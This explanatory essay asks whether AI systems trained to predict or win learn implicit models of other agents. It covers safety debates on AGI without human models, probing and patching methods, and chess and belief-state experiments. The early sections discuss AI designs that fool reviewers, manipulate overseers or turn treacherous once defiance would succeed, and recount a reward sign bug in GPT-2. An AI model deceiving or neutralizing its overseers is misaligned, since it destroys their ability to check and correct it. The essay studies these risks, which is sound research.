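# Whether AI systems trained only to predict or to win learn to model other agents

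## The proposal to build an AI that knows nothing about people

AI safety researchers use the term "human modeling" for whatever a machine-learning system represents about people, including what they want, what they know and how they react. Engineers often build it in on purpose, for instance when they train a chatbot on human ratings of its answers. It can also arise unintentionally, because a program trained only to predict data or to win a game may do better if it has information about the people or other agents who shape the data or the outcome. Some researchers have suggested building powerful AI systems that know as little about people as possible, in the hope that such systems could not deceive or manipulate those in charge of them. That hope depends on whether an AI with no concept of people can still learn to defeat their interference.

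The interference comes from overseers, which are people or human-run processes that check a system's behavior and can reject or correct it. Neutralizing an overseer means making the check or correction ineffective, whether or not the system represents the overseer. Bacteria that evolve resistance to an antibiotic neutralize a doctor's treatment without any concept of a doctor, so the answer to the question isn't obviously no. But bacteria do this through many generations of blind trial and error. People who want an AI without human models mostly worry about a system more like a con artist, who has to understand the victim.

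### The case for leaving people out

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set out their reasons in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Kumar worked at the AI company DeepMind, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe. They were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

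Suppose engineers want an AGI to design the mass transit system for a new city. They think it is probably safe but aren't certain, so they first run it in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, on data from a made-up city and then from some much stranger ones. It produces sensible-looking designs, with metrics and arguments to support them. The engineers must then decide whether to go ahead with the real city.

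Kumar and Garrabrant answer that a lot depends on whether the system models humans. The engineers judge the designs by looking at them, so they are checking whether a design looks good to people. A system that models transit but not its reviewers can pass review mainly by producing good designs. A system that also models what reviewers approve of can pass with bad designs that look good, and is more likely to do so where these are easier to produce than good ones. In an invented example, half of a system's designs are good, and good designs always look good. If one in ten bad designs also looks good, a design that passes review has a 91 percent chance of being good. If the system models its reviewers so well that nine in ten bad designs look good, the chance falls to 53 percent, even though the reviewers do the same work.

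Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independent audits. Human modeling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the auditors' judgment, meaning that the two become more statistically dependent. They compare this to a student studying for an exam from past papers. The student's score then measures skill at exams, and the higher it rises, the less it reflects knowledge of the subject.

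Leaving out human models doesn't entirely remove the problem, as Kumar and Garrabrant admit. If a design looks flawed, the engineers will reject it, debug the system and try again. After enough rounds, they may end up with a system whose designs fool them even though it contains no model of them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection across rounds to be less dangerous than human modeling, because a system that models its reviewers can optimize against them during every run. That seems right for a few rounds, but it is less reassuring when there are thousands or millions, as there easily can be once a computer does the rejecting.

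Their other main worry is manipulation. A good psychological model of the people involved makes it easier to break into secured computers, hide activity and talk people into things. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that a bug may leave engineers with a slightly different system from the one they designed, and that human modeling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". If a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong in the goal, it is also better for the goal to concern solving puzzles than what people like and dislike. OpenAI later made this mistake on a small scale while training the language model GPT-2 on human ratings, when a bug flipped the sign of the reward. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so while the researchers slept, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

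Kumar and Garrabrant also raise most of the objections to their proposal themselves. It is unclear how to get useful work from a system that has no information about what people want. Transit serves passengers, so even stating a transit task requires mentioning people, and abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. For some jobs, modeling humans may be the best way to perform well. Preventing a system from learning about a particular subject is also a hard technical problem. They still wanted more engineering work on the idea because they thought the field had neglected it.

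### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of Garrabrant's institute, had sketched a similar machine earlier. *Behaviorist genie*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, defines it as an AI that does not model minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. A "genie" here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. "Behaviorist" refers to the psychologists of B. F. Skinner's school, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads.

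So the genie would still know some things about people. It might have an approved model in which humans walk through doors and need to eat. The design could even allow a more detailed model of the programmers, enough to capture some of their intentions but not enough to manipulate them. Yudkowsky hoped the restriction would avoid several problems at once: deception and manipulation of programmers, simulated people detailed enough to suffer, runaway self-improvement, and reasoning about distant hostile superintelligences. An AI that understood material objects and technology very well could still do important things.

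The proposal has severe requirements, including a reliable way to detect every attempt by the AI to model humans or anything they partly affect, which includes most of what happens in a city. Human monitors could instead approve each new subject, but they would have to keep up with an AI that may try to open a new human-related subject every second. Even if these requirements were met, most of the ordinary safety problems would remain unsolved, according to Arbital.

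Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented under the Arbital article that he doubted anyone would accept so large a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also found it hard to imagine control methods that work until the AI starts thinking about people and then fail. Such a failure would point to a deep flaw that would probably cause trouble some other way. On this view, keeping the AI ignorant of people would hide the flaw without fixing it. A defender could reply that the restriction is still worth having while control methods are immature, though it only helps if ignorance actually prevents the harm.

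### What Garrabrant and Shah disagreed about

In February 2021 Garrabrant discussed the idea with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Bensinger (2021) published the transcript that August as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Garrabrant's main reason for the idea had changed since the 2019 post. He still thought modeling humans was close to manipulating them, but he now meant that the two would look similar to someone inspecting the system. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of serious effort, overseers might learn to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about humans. He saw no hope that they could tell whether a system was thinking about humans in order to help them or to manipulate them. If that's right, the sensible rule is to prohibit all thinking about humans, because no one could enforce a narrower one.

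Shah agreed that oversight gets harder near manipulation, though he was much more optimistic about oversight in general. He proposed rating how much a system models humans on a scale from 0 to 10, and claimed that the rating depends mainly on the system's task. An AI that does physics will need to know little about people and one that does sales will need to know a lot, mostly regardless of where their training feedback comes from.

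Garrabrant pressed Shah on the feedback, since several leading safety proposals have humans oversee how a system reasons as well as what it concludes. One is iterated amplification, in which an AI learns from human experts who have AI helpers. Shah conceded the point. He said feedback on results can be fairly independent of humans, but feedback on reasoning probably can't be, because there seems to be no neat standard of good reasoning that is independent of humans. The system will therefore pick up information about its graders. He guessed that overseeing the process might multiply the information about humans tenfold for a physics system, a number he said he had made up, but would make little difference for a marketing system.

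Shah concluded from this that avoiding human models rules out human oversight of an AI's thinking, and that such oversight might greatly improve safety. He called this the main counterargument to avoiding human models. Garrabrant accepted that there was a drawback. Without human guidance, a system has to learn how to reason by something like a long evolutionary search, and the result may be alien and hard to understand. He regarded the two dangers as different in kind and wanted people working on both. Shah would have put his effort into oversight, while nudging AI companies toward physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing.

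Shah argued that the physics system would be safe because it could not carry out a treacherous turn, a switch from good behavior to open defiance once defiance would succeed. Succeeding, he reasoned, requires a model of humans. He mostly believed this for systems somewhat smarter than people. For much smarter ones, he worried that a system with goals would seek resources, start learning about the outside world, and come to know about humans very quickly. Neither man spent long on whether a system could defeat its overseers with a lesser kind of model, or with none. Asking that requires a finer scale than 0 to 10 and a way to place systems on it.

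### Predictors, winners and self-play

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Training changes these numbers a little at a time to improve a score. Nobody specifies what the network should represent, and training keeps whatever improves the score.

A predictor is a learner trained only to assign high probability to the next item in its data. The usual score is the sum of log p(next item | earlier items) over the dataset. A simple example is a phone keyboard that guesses the next word. Its score doesn't measure whether it can identify the writer, but a lawyer and a teenager continue the same sentence differently, so a keyboard that detects which of them is typing will guess better.

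A winner is a learner whose training rewards only a score or a win rate, as in a video game. Developers often train winners through self-play, in which the program plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent improves as it does.

An agent model is anything inside a system that carries information about another agent and affects what the system does. It is implicit if it arose because it helped the training objective, without a designer building it in or asking for it. Many designers do ask for one, and *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) lists a family of game-playing methods that add a separate training task of predicting what other agents will do. The older literature uses "implicit" a bit differently. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) base the distinction on where the information is held, not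 on how it arose. They call a model explicit if it takes in the history of an interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action, class of behavior, goals or beliefs. They call modeling implicit if the information is held inside some other structure, such as a set of strategies that each happen to suit one opponent.

### Reading and changing a network's internal states

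When a network processes an input, its internal units take on values called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a specified fact from those activations. A researcher can test whether a poker network represents its opponent as reckless by recording activations from many hands, labeling each hand by the kind of opponent, training the probe on some hands, and testing it on the rest.

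A probe's success shows that the information is in the network, but not that the network uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) insist on this distinction in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals. A probe can also do well by exploiting quirks of the data, so they want researchers to keep probes simple and report how well the same kind of probe does on a control task, such as predicting arbitrary labels.

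Activation patching tests for use. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the activations from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the output moves toward what the second input produced, the copied part matters. Barez and colleagues give a standard measure of how far it moves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{M(\text{first input, patched}) - M(\text{first input})}{M(\text{second input}) - M(\text{first input})}$$

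Here M is the behavior being studied. Suppose that, holding the same cards, the poker network folds 10 percent of the time against a reckless opponent and 90 percent of the time against a cautious one. Patching the "cautious" activations into the run against the reckless opponent raises folding from 10 to 70 percent. Recovery is 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 0.75, so the patched part accounts for most of the difference. In a companion test, researchers delete the part and check whether the behavior disappears.

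*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says patching supports "definitive causal claims", which is too strong. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that a patch shows a causal contribution in one setup and doesn't explain the whole algorithm. *Position* (2026), a paper on the hidden assumptions in such work, adds that the patch might activate a parallel mechanism that is normally inactive. Patching is still much better evidence than a probe alone.

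### Five grades of agent modeling

These tools let us say what a system represents about other agents and what evidence would show that it does. The five grades run from least to most general.

1. The system absorbs the other's effects into the environment. A commuter learns that a certain road is slow at five o'clock. Other drivers cause the jam, but she could hold exactly the same fact about a road that floods. The evidence here is mostly behavioral: replace the other agent with one that acts differently, and the system carries on as before until it has relearned.

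2. The system has a variable for the other's type. A waiter sorts diners into hurried and unhurried and serves them accordingly. To establish this grade, a probe should read the type from encounters it did not train on, and patching in the activations for another type should change the system's behavior as a real change of diner would.

3. The system predicts the other's acts or view. A goalkeeper leans left because this striker usually shoots left, and a cyclist hangs back because the truck driver can't see her. A probe should find the coming act, or what the other can see, in cases where the system itself would act or see differently. Altering that prediction by patching should alter the response to match.

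4. The system attributes beliefs and goals. A man moves the cookies while his roommate is out and expects her to look in the old cupboard. He knows where they are, and his forecast rests on where she thinks they are. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Testing for it takes cases where belief and truth come apart. A probe should read off both separately, and patching the belief alone should change what the system expects the other to do while its own record of the facts stays put.

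5. The system has a general concept of such agents. A traveler walks into a fish auction in a country she has never visited and soon works out who wants which crate and who is bluffing. The evidence is success with unfamiliar agents in situations unlike those of training. Ideally, patching would also show the same internal part at work in the old settings and the new ones, since a large collection of separate tricks can look like a concept from outside. A concept of people is this grade applied to humans.

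The first grade may sound too trivial to count, but it has a precise basis. Say that a system in situation s takes action a, another agent takes action b, and the two together lead to situation s′ with probability T(s, a, b, s′). If the other agent always chooses b with the same probability π(b | s), the system faces

$$T'(s,a,s') = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,T(s,a,b,s')$$

and the other agent has vanished from the left-hand side. As Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, point out, ordinary single-agent learning is then enough. It can fail once the other agent adapts. That is why an overseer who always runs the same check is, from the system's side, no different from weather, and why one who changes the check in response is harder to absorb.

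Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms into five levels by how they cope with changing opponents: ignoring them, forgetting old data, responding to an assumed kind of opponent, learning a model of the opponent, and theory of mind, in which the algorithm treats the opponent as modeling it in turn. These levels describe what designers put into an algorithm, whereas the grades describe what researchers find in a system after training. An algorithm from the lowest level could therefore, in principle, produce a network that earns a fairly high grade.

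Showing that a system falls short of a grade is much harder than showing that it reaches one. According to Barez and colleagues, concluding from a poor probe result that a network does not encode something is a misuse of probes, since the information may be there in a form the probe can't read. This is a problem for Garrabrant's plan in particular. A probe that flags thoughts about humans would be useful to his overseers, but they would also need to be confident that the system has no such thoughts when the probe flags nothing.

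## A chess-move predictor that learned how strong the players were

The clearest case of a predictor that models people comes from chess. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks to predict, one character at a time, the text of 16 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Each game was a line of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with no names or ratings attached. The smaller network had 25 million adjustable numbers in 8 layers, and the larger had 50 million in 16. Both started with these numbers set at random, and Karvonen gave them neither the rules nor a description of the board.

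Both networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. They keep a list of 512 numbers for each character of input, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. These lists are the activations that Karvonen probed.

The networks learned to play reasonable chess. The larger one chose legal moves 99.8 percent of the time and won more often than it lost against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess engine. That setting has an Elo rating of about 1300, on a scale that runs from roughly 500 for beginners to 3000 for the best humans. Memorized games can't explain this, because in a sample of 100 games, every one had diverged from all the games in the training data by the tenth turn. Probes could identify the contents of each square with 99.6 percent accuracy. When Karvonen erased a piece from the activations without changing the text, 92 percent of the network's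 moves were legal on the altered board, compared with 41 percent without the edit.

Kenneth Li and colleagues had earlier found a similar internal board in a network trained on Othello games. But those games consisted of random legal moves, so the network had no players to learn about. Karvonen's games came from people, who differ a lot in ability.

### Reading skill from the activations

Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. He skipped the early part of the game because it reveals little about a player's skill. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) reports that a simple statistical model that sorted players into seven skill groups from the first eight moves on each side was right at most 31.7 percent of the time. Karvonen's probe missed the true rating by 150 points on average, but the same kind of probe, trained on a network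 with no chess training, missed by only 215. Most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle was rarely far off.

He therefore switched to an easier, more clear-cut question, whether a player's rating was below 1550 or above 2050. The probe got this right 90.5 percent of the time on the larger network and 88.6 percent on the smaller one. On untrained networks of the same two sizes, it scored 69.3 and 70.2 percent.

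An untrained network has learned nothing about chess or chess players, but its activations still depend on the text, in a scrambled way. If weak players' games look different on the page, perhaps because they lose pieces sooner, a probe trained on thousands of labeled games can learn to detect the difference from those activations. Probes on the untrained network reached 69.3 percent accuracy this way. Training the network raised that by 21 points to 90.5 percent, cutting the errors from 31 in every hundred players to fewer than 10. That is a large effect, though only about half the 40-point gain that a comparison with a coin toss would suggest. Karvonen could not explain why the probes on untrained networks did better at deeper layers.

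The probe for skill worked best at the last layer, whereas the probes for the board worked best at earlier layers. Karvonen guesses that the network works out the position and some candidate moves while separately estimating skill. The skill estimate would then affect which candidate the network predicts, but probing alone can't test this explanation.

### Adding skill to the activations

To find out whether the network uses its estimate, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The result is a direction in the space of activations, which one can call v. He then let the network play while replacing its activations x with

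$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

at several layers and at every character of the game. A positive α pushes the network toward "strong players" and a negative one toward "weak players". This is a cruder relative of activation patching, since it shifts the activations by a fixed amount. Karvonen kept α small enough that over 98 percent of moves stayed legal.

Each version played 5,000 games against Stockfish's weakest setting from the normal starting position, and another 5,000 from positions reached after 20 random moves. The win rates below count a draw as half a win.

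| Network and starting board | Unchanged | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Larger, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Smaller, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The unchanged network did badly after random moves (second row), partly, it seems, because it predicts likely moves instead of trying to win. Twenty random moves look like the work of terrible players, who are likely to keep playing terrible moves. Karvonen checked this by running his skill probe on 4,000 games that began randomly, and it classified 99.4 percent of them as low skill. Adding the skill direction pushed the estimate back up, and the network began predicting better moves. It regained about half of the gap between 16.7 percent and its normal 69.6 percent. The rest of the gap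 may remain because the positions were strange or the adjustment was crude.

There was much less to gain in games from the normal starting position. Karvonen suggests this is because the average player in the training data was rated 1690, stronger than the network could play, so the network was already playing about as well as it could.

The gains are better evidence than the losses that the network's skill estimate affects how well it plays. Nearly any damage to a chess network will make it lose, so general damage could explain the fall from 69.6 to 11.9 percent, although the moves did stay legal. An accidental change is much less likely to improve a network. Since Karvonen didn't retrain it, the network must already have been able to play better after a random opening, and the low skill estimate suppressed that ability.

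The experiment doesn't show whether the direction represents White's skill or the overall level of the game. Lichess usually pairs people with similar ratings, so the two nearly always match, and Karvonen added the direction throughout the text, on both players' moves. Games between badly mismatched players would help to separate them. Karvonen measured only wins, so it would also be useful to test whether the adjusted network gets better at predicting strong players' moves in particular. The estimate is an implicit agent model under either interpretation.

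Karvonen's text had no names, ratings or words about people, but the moves contained information about the players' skill. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to keep a system ignorant of people by cleaning its data, because there was nothing about people to delete.

### Why prediction rewards a skill estimate

Suppose there are two kinds of player, equally common. A strong player finds the best move 80 percent of the time and a weak one 40 percent. Before the game starts, the right forecast is a 60 percent chance that the player will find the best move.

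Now the player finds three best moves in a row. A strong player does this with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and a weak one with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. By Bayes's rule,

$$P(\text{strong} \mid \text{three best moves}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.512}{0.5 \times 0.512 + 0.5 \times 0.064} \approx 0.89$$

and the forecast of a fourth best move becomes

$$0.89 \times 0.8 + 0.11 \times 0.4 \approx 0.76.$$

A predictor that ignored the player's record would still forecast 0.60. On the logarithmic score used in training (in natural logarithms), the forecast of 0.76 scores 0.23 higher if the player finds the best move a fourth time and 0.49 lower if the player blunders. Because blunders are rarer, the better-informed forecast gains about 0.05 per move on average. Karvonen's dataset contained 6.5 billion characters, and training can exploit a small gain that recurs so often.

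In this example, the predictor only needs to store the current odds that the player is strong, not the whole game. It doubles those odds after each best move and divides them by three after each mistake. A real network's task is harder because nobody labels the best moves for it, so it has to learn which features of the text go with strong play.

### The general result about hidden states

Chess skill is one instance of something much broader. Mathematicians often describe a source of data as a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. The observer's belief state is a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the symbols so far. If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then after symbol x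 it becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where entry i, j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j, and **1** is a column of ones that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the chess example the states are "strong" and "weak" and never change during a game. The matrix for a best move then has 0.8 and 0.4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and applying the rule three times takes the probability of "strong" from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89.

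An optimal predictor has to track this distribution, called the belief state, or something that carries the same information. The past affects the future only through the hidden state, so the belief state contains everything in the history that is useful for prediction. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any summary of the history that predicts the future as well as the full history does. The predictor can't discard any part of the belief state that affects the future, because its predictions would eventually become less accurate.

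However, a predictor need not distinguish two histories that give the same probabilities for every possible future, as *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) explains. It can therefore ignore hidden differences that never affect what it observes. Also, the theorem is about networks that carry a single memory forward, whereas a transformer can look back at the earlier text at every step. It could in principle work out what it needs afresh each time. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether trained transformers contain belief states.

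An experiment by Riechers and colleagues closely resembles the chess example. They trained transformers on sequences of coin flips, each from one coin in a bag of differently biased coins. To predict well, a transformer has to infer which coin produced the sequence, much as Karvonen's network had to infer how strong the players were. The transformers' errors shrank over each sequence at close to the rate Bayes's rule predicts.

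In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on data from a source with three hidden states. An ideal observer's belief about the current state is a probability distribution over the three, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For this source, the points the observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to the ideal beliefs and recovered the fractal. It emerged gradually over training, and it vanished when they shuffled which belief went with which input, so the fitting procedure had not created it.

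In the chess example, the forecast is always 0.4 plus 0.4 times the probability that the player is strong, so a probe couldn't distinguish a belief about the player from a forecast of the next move. Shai and colleagues' second experiment addresses this ambiguity by using a source in which different belief states often give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later ones. Distances between the network's activations matched distances between beliefs very well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-symbol forecasts poorly (0.31). The network was keeping information that didn't yet help it predict the next symbol, spread over several layers, none of which held all of it.

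These networks were tiny, and the team had not tested whether the networks computed their beliefs by anything like Bayes's rule. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found evidence that they do, at least approximately. The attention heads, which are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, carry out a version of Bayes's rule limited to what attention can calculate.

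Real text depends on many hidden variables at once. A chess transcript, for example, depends on both players' skill, the opening and how tired the players are. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on data generated by five independent hidden processes. Representing one joint distribution over all five would take 242 dimensions, while five separate distributions take only 10. The trained transformer used about 11. When the researchers added noise that made the separate version less accurate, the networks still learned it first and moved away from it only slowly. If larger networks also represent hidden variables separately, that would help explain why Karvonen could find one direction for skill and shift the model's activations along it without ruining everything else.

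The evidence is weaker outside toy data. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) pushed a language model's activations in one of eight hidden directions while it wrote ordinary-looking text, switching to a neighboring direction every 20 or so words and word fragments. A new network of 110 million parameters, trained only on this text, learned to track the direction. A probe identified the current direction 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing and 76.2 percent for an ideal observer with full access to the writing model. The match to the ideal observer's beliefs was moderate (R² = 0.49). But a control network trained on text where the directions switched in no particular order scored 0.41 on the same text. So most of the score comes from recognizing the current direction, and only a little from having learned how one direction leads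 to another.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched a full-size language model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, without knowing in advance what hidden variables to expect. In five of the 13 candidate structures, the whole structure predicted the next word better than its best single component did. Changing the model's activations gave further support to only one of those five, which seems to concern whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Levinson reasonably calls the evidence preliminary.

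### What a chess predictor has no reason to learn

Skill is a type variable, the second of the five grades. Karvonen's network learned to estimate players' skill without being trained to do so. It also predicts what people will do next, which resembles the third grade, but that was its training task. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the network represents what a player wants or has noticed.

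The theory gives a reason to expect this. A hidden trait is worth tracking only if it changes the predictions. If strong and weak players both found the best move 60 percent of the time, seeing three best moves in a row would not change the odds that a player was strong. Lichess players also differ in eye color, but that doesn't affect their moves, so training on moves won't make a network represent it. Training also doesn't reward representing a trait that all the players share. Almost everyone in the data was human, so the network could learn general human habits as part of how chess games go, without any variable for "human".

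Beliefs and goals also vary little in chess, because both players see the whole board and usually want to win. Players do overlook things, and a very good predictor might gain from tracking what a player has missed, but Karvonen did not look for that. Ordinary writing is full of people who want different things and are wrong about different things, so language models, which train on it, have much more reason to model beliefs and goals as well as skill.

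*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of networks each trained on players from one narrow range of ratings. Each network predicted best near its own range. The worst combination, a network trained on 1900-rated players predicting 1100-rated ones, matched 46 percent of moves, and the best matched just over 52 percent. Even a serious mistake about skill therefore lowers accuracy by only around six percentage points. Karvonen's networks learned to estimate skill even though the gain in accuracy was roughly that small.

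A predictor can also use a trait only if the player's moves show it early enough, and a single game shows a limited amount about a player. The best move in a chess position depends only on the position, including details such as castling rights, but the move a person will play also depends on the person. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chessformer* that earlier moves may therefore help a predictor, since players form plans and reveal weaknesses. In this respect, predictors differ from programs trained to find the best move, such as the Leela chess network.

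### Predictors that are told who is playing

Most later systems for predicting human moves don't have to infer skill, because their designers supply the ratings. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate Maia networks with a single one that takes both players' ratings as input, and gained almost two percentage points in accuracy. Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3, with 79 million parameters, now has the best result so far, matching 57.1 percent of moves. GPT-3.5, a general language model not built for chess, matched 53.7 percent on the same test.

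Allie, the program introduced in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), predicts a person's moves, how long they will think, and when they will resign. Its predicted thinking times correlate with the true times at 0.70. It resigned in 86 percent of the positions where a human did and in 0.1 percent of those where the human played on. In 7,483 online games, a version that searches longer where it expects a person to think longer came within 49 Elo points of its opponents' strength on average. These results show that a predictor can capture much of a person's outward behavior with little more than a rating and a record of the game. They aren't evidence that Allie models skill implicitly, because its designers supplied the ratings.

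Skill is also a coarse description of a player, since two people with the same rating may differ in how aggressive they are or how much they calculate. Researchers have tried to capture these differences by tuning a network to one player. According to *Matilda* (2026), which describes a chess program of that name, the early method raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points but needed at least 5,000 of the player's games, and was useless with about 1,000. In *Learning to Imitate with Less*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) cut the requirement to 20 games by starting from the most similar player in a reference set, which raised accuracy from 51.4 to 53.2 percent. Karvonen's networks were given one anonymous game at a time, which offers little evidence of a player's style, and modeling that style would have improved their predictions only slightly. They therefore probably learned much less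 about individual style than about skill.

The share of moves a model predicts correctly may understate how well it captures a person's play. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 world champions and found that when the model searched ahead, it matched fewer of their moves but its overall style came closer to theirs.

In *Amadeus*, Hanna (2026) tested whether models of individual chess players still work when they play each other. Hanna built models of eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, using only their games against people outside the group. Hanna then had each pair of models play 10,000 games and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight players. One version of the models reproduced the players' choice of openings well enough that, of all 40,320 ways to match the eight models to the eight names, the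 correct one fitted best. All eight are among the strongest players in the world, so estimates of their skill could hardly have been enough to match them. However, the same version barely improved the forecast of who would win, and a model can copy a player's preference for certain openings without representing any of the player's reasons for it.

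## Programs trained by self-play in chess, poker and a cooking game

Karvonen's chess-move predictor learned to estimate skill because its data came from people of very different ability. A program trained by self-play plays only with versions of itself, so it may learn little about anyone else. What it learns depends on the game, especially on whether the other player is an opponent or a partner.

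### Looking for the opponent inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess program built around a neural network. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and a forecast of the game's result. In normal play, a search program uses both to explore what might follow, then plays the move it has explored most. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), the network learns from games Leela plays against itself. For every position in those games, training moves the network's probabilities toward the share of the search that went into each move, and its forecast toward the actual result.

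This procedure doesn't require the network to represent an opponent. But the network learns to imitate a search that considers the other side's replies, so it will score better if it does some of that analysis internally. The designers do label each piece in the input as belonging to the side about to move or to the other side.

For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues switched off the search and studied the network alone. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. A slightly smaller network of the same kind has reached a Lichess rating of over 2600 without search.

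The researchers started from 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a much weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both sides' moves, and a player has to foresee it to find the knight move by calculation.

To test whether Leela does this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They altered each position slightly, for example by removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked but the weaker network's output hardly changed. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered position into a run on the original one. Copying the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50 percent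 to 13 percent. The largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares averaged 0.55, enough to lower the probability from 50 percent to 37 percent.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting one of this head's attention weights to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified where the third move would land with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent on an untrained copy of the network.

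All this evidence concerns Leela's own next move. The opponent's reply seemed to matter much less, and Jenner and colleagues were unsure why. Their puzzles also made the reply hard to study, because in 83 percent of them the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, so the first and second moves land on the same square.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, avoided this problem by sorting puzzles according to which moves share a square, so that he could examine replies on squares no other move used. He also extended the analysis to lines of five and seven moves. Probes predicted both sides' upcoming moves with high accuracy, although they were less accurate on the opponent's second reply than on Leela's move after it. Probes on an untrained network also did notably better on the first reply than on later moves, so training does not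 explain all of the accuracy on that reply.

Patching gave different results. Leela's own third and fifth moves affected its choice, though how much varied widely between types of puzzle, and its seventh had a small effect. An opponent's reply on its own square had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle.

### Why the reply might not show up

It would be easy to conclude that Leela knows what the opponent will do and ignores it. But patching might miss the reply even if Leela uses it. A player who looks three moves ahead values a first move a as

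$$V(a) = \min_b \max_c v(a,b,c)$$

where b is the opponent's reply, c is the player's next move, and v is how good the resulting position is for the player. The opponent picks the reply that is worst for the player, and the player then picks the best continuation.

If a patch removes the opponent's best reply from this calculation, the minimum runs over weaker replies, so V(a) rises or stays the same and the player still chooses a. Removing the player's own best continuation lowers V(a) or leaves it unchanged, and the player may drop the move. The researchers measured how much each patch reduced the probability of the correct move, so they would detect the second kind of damage but could easily miss the first. Jenner and colleagues suggest this as one explanation. Another is that the replies in their puzzles were obvious, because they kept only puzzles in which even the weaker network gave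 the reply at least a 50 percent chance.

A better test would use positions where a tempting first move fails because of a single reply. If Leela uses its information about replies, erasing the information about that reply should make it play the tempting move. Cruz adds that patching one square at a time can miss information that the network spreads over several components, and that the results can't show whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

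So Leela contains information about what a strong opponent will play, but it remains unproven that Leela uses it. It's also unclear whether the information is about an opponent. The third grade of agent modeling requires a system to predict what another agent will do when the system itself would do something else. In these puzzles, the opponent's reply is the best move available, which Leela would probably also play from that side. Researchers could test positions where weak players usually reply badly, and check whether the probe recovers the likely reply or the best one. Leela's training encourages it to represent only the best reply. The training also does little to encourage estimates of an opponent's skill, because Leela's opponents were about as good as it was.

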